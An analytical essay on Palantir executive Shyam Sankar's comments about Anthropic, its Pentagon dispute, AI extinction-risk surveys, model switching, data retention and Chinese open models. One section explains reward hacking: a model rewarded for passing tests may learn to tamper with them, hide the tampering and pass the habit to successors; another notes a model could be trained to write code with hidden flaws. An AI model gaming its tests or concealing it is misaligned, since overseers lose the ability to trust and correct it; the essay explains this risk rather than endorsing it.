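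The best evidence on what researchers think about the risk is now three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Sankar would have some grounds for caution about these results, because only around 15% of those invited took part and donors linked to effective altruism have funded AI Impacts, the group behind the survey.

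Even so, the results make Coxon's 10% look fairly ordinary. The survey covered the views of researchers around the world on AI, not their moral philosophy, and most respondents were optimists. That would make it harder for Sankar to argue that the results only show how far a doomsday cult's ideology has spread.

The claim is much stronger when applied to Anthropic. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls the company "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the earliest effective altruists. *The sad decline of effective altruism* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, now works on safety at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. She told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism", but the movement has clearly influenced the company's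 circle. These ties help explain why Anthropic's leaders took an early interest in catastrophic risk. They explain less about the Pentagon dispute, because people who aren't effective altruists can also object to mass surveillance or unreliable weapons.

### Theology and technical criticism

On CBS, Sankar called Coxon's 10% a theological critique rather than a scientific one. No experiment produced the number, and Coxon probably could not say why it is 10% and not 5%. But there is a technical argument for worries like his, which starts with how developers make a model.

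Developers build a model through a training process that makes small changes to billions of numbers inside it, favours the changes that improve its score, and repeats this many times. Because developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, safety researchers such as Nate Soares describe AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted", a distinction he discussed with Greenberg (2025) in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* Training reinforces whatever raises the score, which may not be what the developers wanted. If they reward a model each time its code passes a set of tests, for example, it may learn to write better code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. The developers can correct the scoring if they notice the tampering, but a model that hides it well will keep its reward.

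Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, also traces some of the danger to training. One reader of the transcript of *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* took its main point to be that an AI's own interests could conflict with humanity's. Engels is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said there was a serious risk that today's systems are not aligned well enough to do this safely, meaning that their goals do not match people's closely enough. A model that has learned to tamper with tests might pass the habit on to its successor, and people would be less likely to catch it if they were no longer doing the work themselves.

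None of this requires faith, because researchers can train a model on a badly designed score and see what it learns. The weak part of the argument is the long step from there to human extinction, and Sankar had good reason to ask Douthat why better models should suddenly "turn us into house cats". An engineer can reasonably give an old bridge a one-in-ten chance of failing, because engineers have seen plenty of other bridges fail. Nobody has seen a superintelligent AI do anything, so the 10% is a much rougher guess, though it is still a guess about a machine.

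Sankar's evidence does not answer the technical argument either. His example of the nurse in Tampa shows that current models can be useful under close human supervision, which few safety researchers would deny, but not how a far more capable model would behave with less supervision. To show that the researchers are wrong, Sankar needs to identify which step in their reasoning fails, and explaining their psychology does not do that.

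### What each company sells

Anthropic sells models, so it gains when investors and customers believe that models are becoming enormously powerful. Warnings about that power can therefore also serve as advertising, as Sankar suggested to Douthat. But they can also cost the company and its employees money. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business by insisting on limits, and employees who call for a slowdown may be reducing the value of their own shares. Coxon says he quit before his equity vested, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, which suggests that he meant what he said.

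Palantir sells software that lets customers swap one AI model for another, so it gains when they see models as interchangeable. In April 2025, Sankar was already arguing that models had become a commodity and that the value now lay in tools for deploying AI agents safely, according to TBPN Digest's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar on enterprise AI autonomy, defense reformation* (2025). If one lab might soon build a model far better than its rivals', the choice of model would matter much more, and Palantir's software perhaps less.

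Douthat suggested a different interest, saying it would be convenient for Sankar to believe that the moral stakes were limited, since Palantir constantly has to decide whom to trust with powerful technology. Sankar called this the "facile view" and said his opinion came from building things every day. That experience gives his opinion some weight, but Anthropic's researchers also build things every day, and many of them have reached the opposite conclusion.

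Sankar told Douthat that he wanted more powerful models. He compared them to electricity, which is worth little until somebody builds machines that run on it. In his analogy, Palantir makes the machines and companies like Anthropic run the power stations.

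## What Sankar said in the interview, and how far the record supports it

Stratechery published Ben Thompson's conversation with Sankar on Thursday 29 October 2026. This account of their exchange about Anthropic comes from Constantin's 1 November report for the news site The Next Web, which quotes Sankar's answer but paraphrases the question. Thompson told Sankar that Palantir had been the channel for Anthropic's national security work and asked if he had any regrets. "Yes, we were stuck in the middle. I don't regret it," Sankar replied. He added, "We still work with Anthropic, we work with both frontier labs."

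Sankar's "yes" must be a reply to Thompson's observation, because he ruled out regret immediately afterwards. He added that many of the parties had probably handled the dispute badly, and that Palantir had since worked hard to make it safe for customers to switch models.

Thompson's observation was broadly right about classified work, but Palantir was not Anthropic's only route to the government. Agencies could also get Claude through Amazon, and Anthropic had its own agreement with the Pentagon from July 2025. The failed contract talks began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform.

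### "Stuck in the middle"

No public account puts Palantir in those talks, but it stood to lose a lot because an important customer and an important supplier were fighting. On 5 March, Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, treated the dispute as a danger to Palantir. Reuters had reported the day before that the company would have to rebuild parts of Maven. If Palantir had obeyed Hegseth's post of 27 February, its commercial business would also have lost a supplier.

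But according to a senior Pentagon official, a Palantir executive told the Pentagon about the conversation with Anthropic after the Maduro raid, and Michael has said that the conversation made him worry about relying on Claude. The executive may well have been right to report it, since anyone who thinks a component might fail during a military operation ought to tell the customer. Still, Palantir's decision to report it hurt Anthropic.

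Palantir had also worked hard to get into the middle, and the credit its executives claimed makes it hard to see the company as a bystander in October. Sankar had boasted in 2024 that it was the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments. On 10 June 2026, Karp told CNBC that most of the things Anthropic talked about in public were running on Palantir, according to *Alex Karp* (2026), a summary of the interview. He also said Maven took valuable language models and made them "actually lethal and useful on the battlefield".

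Sankar's remark that many parties mishandled the dispute is easier to defend, partly because it is vague. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic. Michael left a meeting with Anthropic believing that commanders would have to call the company in an emergency, so somebody probably explained that offer badly. Sankar may or may not have counted Palantir among the parties at fault.

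### "I don't regret it"

People who say they don't regret a decision may mean that it was reasonable at the time or that they like how it turned out. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody can be glad of the result, even though the decision was unreasonable.

Given what Palantir knew in November 2024, its decision to work with Anthropic looks reasonable. Claude was one of the best models available, and Amazon could already run it for the government. Palantir could have seen the risk, because Anthropic's published usage policy ruled out weapons work and Palantir was offering Claude to military customers. But the same policy let Anthropic agree to looser terms with particular agencies, which it had already done once. Palantir would have found it much harder to foresee that a disagreement over those terms would lead the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

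Maven's later dependence on Claude is harder to defend. By April 2025, Palantir was running several models in parallel, according to TBPN Digest. Yet Maven seems to have had no substitute ready on the classified networks in February 2026. Palantir could not have solved this alone, since another lab's model first had to be available on those networks, but it could have tested Maven's prompts on other models outside them. The work on switching models that Sankar described to Thompson therefore looks like Palantir applying an old policy late to the system that most needed it.

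Palantir has done well. The Pentagon made Maven a program of record ten days after Hegseth's post, and investors valued the company at $412.5 billion in early November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026). Neither fact proves the partnership was a good idea, because Palantir might have done just as well with another lab and avoided the rebuilding. The best argument for the partnership is that it gave Maven's users a capable language model when they had few or no alternatives.

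Anthropic lost its Pentagon business but still did well. Miami Herald's *Palantir CEO takes pointed shot at Anthropic* reports that it filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, and that it last raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. Sankar can more easily be relaxed about the dispute because both companies came through it well.

### "We still work with Anthropic"

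Palantir's documentation supports this for commercial customers. In June 2026, Palantir's *Supported LLMs* listed Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Google as makers of models that work in AIP. Sankar presumably meant by "both frontier labs" that only two companies are at the frontier, but Constantin does not name the second.

A customer's administrator chooses which families of models its staff can use. Some models are unavailable to some customers, for instance because they require their data to stay in a particular region. A new model starts with the label "experimental", a warning that it may not yet work reliably in AIP applications, and staff can try it in a sandbox first, according to Palantir's *Model Catalog*.

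Palantir has also added to its range of Claude models since the ban. In July 2026, five months after Hegseth's post, it announced that AIP customers could use Claude Opus 5 (Palantir, 2026). So Sankar was describing more than old contracts that had not yet been cancelled.

Programmers can send Claude requests through Palantir in Anthropic's own format, according to Palantir's *LLM-provider compatible APIs*. A company can therefore move a program written for Anthropic's service to Palantir with few changes. But using this format makes it harder to switch models, because the company would have to rewrite the program, or add software to translate its requests, before using another developer's model.

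Sankar's statement covers much less of Palantir's government work. Palantir cannot supply Claude to the Pentagon while the exclusion lasts. *Palantir AIP / Foundry*, an unofficial guide for federal data scientists that postdates the ban, still lists Claude in FedStart, the programme through which Anthropic set out to reach federal employees. But the listing does not show that any agency is using Claude.

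Palantir also had a disagreement with Anthropic, apparently separate from the Pentagon's. In September 2026, Insider Monkey's *Palantir and Nvidia Are Restricting Anthropic’s AI* relayed a report that the two companies had tightened restrictions on Anthropic's advanced models over data retention, meaning what a supplier keeps of the data customers send it.

Palantir already had a policy on data retention. When a customer asked on its forum why new models took so long to appear (*Why doesn't AIP support the newer LLM models?*), Palantir replied that it first put safeguards in place, such as "zero data retention where applicable". With zero retention, an insurer can have a model summarize a claimant's medical file, and the lab that supplies the model will keep neither the file nor the summary. But a lab that wants to catch people misusing its models has a reason to store requests, including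 that medical file, and examine them later.

In July, a customer asked on Palantir's forum when Claude Fable 5 would reach AIP. The retention terms might explain the wait, but the customer also asked about new models from OpenAI and xAI, so the wait may just have been the usual delay.

Anthropic made concessions on retention in September, when it released Fable 5.1. Stratechery found the new terms more interesting than the model and attributed the concessions to Anthropic's commercial needs. By the time Sankar spoke to Thompson, the reported reason for Palantir's restrictions had at least weakened. Palantir had responded to terms it disliked by limiting its use of the product, an ordinary commercial remedy. The Pentagon could have done the same in February without calling Anthropic a security risk.

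### What Palantir gains from the answer

An airline that has built its scheduling software on Claude wants to know that Palantir will not drop Anthropic because the government is angry with Anthropic, and that Palantir could replace Claude if it had to. Sankar offered reassurance on both points in a few sentences.

Sankar had to be more careful about the Pentagon. The unofficial guide lists a ten-year, $10 billion agreement between Palantir and the Army, and he is an officer in the Army Reserve. He avoided defending Anthropic's two prohibitions by saying that Palantir had been stuck in the middle, and avoided criticising Hegseth by spreading the blame over "many of the parties".

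Anthropic is a supplier that Palantir's customers want, but investors also see it as a possible competitor. In June, Karp rejected the idea that Anthropic or OpenAI could simply move into Palantir's business. He argued that building a good model is very different from making it useful inside a complicated organisation, according to the Miami Herald. Sankar's answer fits that argument because it presents Anthropic as one of the labs Palantir works with, not one that might replace it. If Anthropic learned to provide the data connections, permissions and logs itself, some customers would have less need for Palantir.

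### Using AI to cut staff

Sankar also told Thompson that almost all the Palantir customers he had seen use AI mainly to cut staff and costs had failed to achieve even that. The customers who were succeeding, he said, wanted to use AI to win their markets. Constantin reports no figures to support this, and outsiders cannot check it without knowing who the customers are.

The claim is hard to reconcile with Sankar's own examples. He had praised an insurer for cutting a two-week underwriting process to three hours, and told CBS that one person could now plan strikes that used to take 50 people. An insurer that saves that much work with AI should be able to employ fewer underwriters if it chooses.

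It may still find this difficult, because saving staff time does not automatically reduce the wage bill. Suppose AI saves each of an insurer's 100 underwriters one day a week. That adds up to 20 jobs, but every underwriter still has four days of work, probably including the hardest cases, so the company has to reorganise the whole department before it can let anyone go. The underwriters also know best where the software goes wrong, and they have little reason to help fix it if they expect to lose their jobs as a result. An insurer that wants to grow can use the same 100 days a week to quote for more business straight away.

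Sankar could therefore be right about what he saw, but there are other explanations. Companies that buy AI mainly to cut costs may already be in trouble, and would have struggled with any new software. Failure is also easier to spot when the goal is to cut 20 jobs by December than when it is to win a market.

He has a commercial reason to prefer his own explanation. Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a ‘Fundraising Shtick’* made a similar point about his earlier remarks on jobs, writing that he "has his reasons to believe that". Palantir's engineers work alongside their customers' employees, who are likely to help more if they don't think the software is meant to replace them.

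### DeepSeek and the future of Chinese open models

Sankar said Palantir does not itself use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that lets anyone download them, but lets commercial customers choose their own models. The model makers listed in Palantir's documentation are all American, but the list is not exhaustive, so it does not contradict him. Nobody outside the company can easily check which models its staff use.

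The distinction between using DeepSeek and letting customers use it is reasonable, because the security risk depends on how the customer runs the model. A manufacturer that sends its designs to a service in China must trust the service's operator. If it downloads the model and runs it on its own computers, it can keep the designs there. The developers could still have trained the model to do something harmful, such as write code with a hidden flaw.

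Sankar also said Chinese labs were behind the frontier for now, and predicted that they would stop releasing open-weight models once they felt they had reached it. His prediction makes commercial sense.

A lab with the second-best model may struggle to charge much for it, so it loses little revenue by giving the model away and gains users, while a lab with the best model gives up far more. Meta's behaviour in October 2026 partly fits this. It kept the weights private when it released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, but three days later it published the weights of another large model, Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, expected the free model to be good enough for many of the buyers Meta needed. The same problem might persuade a Chinese lab to stop giving its models away.

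Meta's example suggests a more modest forecast, in which Chinese labs that catch up keep their best models private and continue to release weaker ones. They also have a reason for openness that Meta lacks, since many foreign companies that would refuse to send their data to a service in China might be willing to run a Chinese model themselves.

Sankar's version will be hard to test because it depends on what the labs feel. If a Chinese lab matches the Americans and still publishes its weights, he can say the lab did not yet feel it was at the frontier. According to TBPN Digest, he was already saying in April 2025 that open models had caught up with closed ones on benchmarks, and the Chinese releases continued. DeepSeek published the code for its Super-Agent after the interview, although code is not the same as a model's weights.

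In July, Thompson (2026) argued in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that the frontier labs would be fine and that the United States needed open alternatives of its own. Palantir has reason to want those too, since it could offer them to both the Pentagon and private companies.

### After the interview

Palantir announced its third-quarter results on 2 November, four days after Stratechery published the interview. Karp used the occasion to promote "Sovereign AI", in which governments buy their own AI systems, and called the moment "purpose-built for Palantir", 24/7 Wall St. reported. He emphasized open-weight models, including ones that Palantir retrains for a customer's work. Claude cannot be used this way because Anthropic does not publish its weights. Palantir can still sell access to Claude, but Karp was telling investors that the next stage of growth would come from something else.

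A month later, Amazon, which had joined Palantir and Anthropic in the 2024 partnership, released the weights of another American model, Ergo. Lambert (2026) discussed it in *Podcast #21* on 2 December, along with the gap between America's open and closed models.

An open model can take work from Claude even if it is worse. Suppose it costs a tenth as much per attempt and completes half as many tasks. Each completed task then costs a fifth as much, counting failed attempts. A Palantir customer sorting invoices might choose the cheaper model and have someone check the results, while one writing software that has to work the first time might still pay for Claude.
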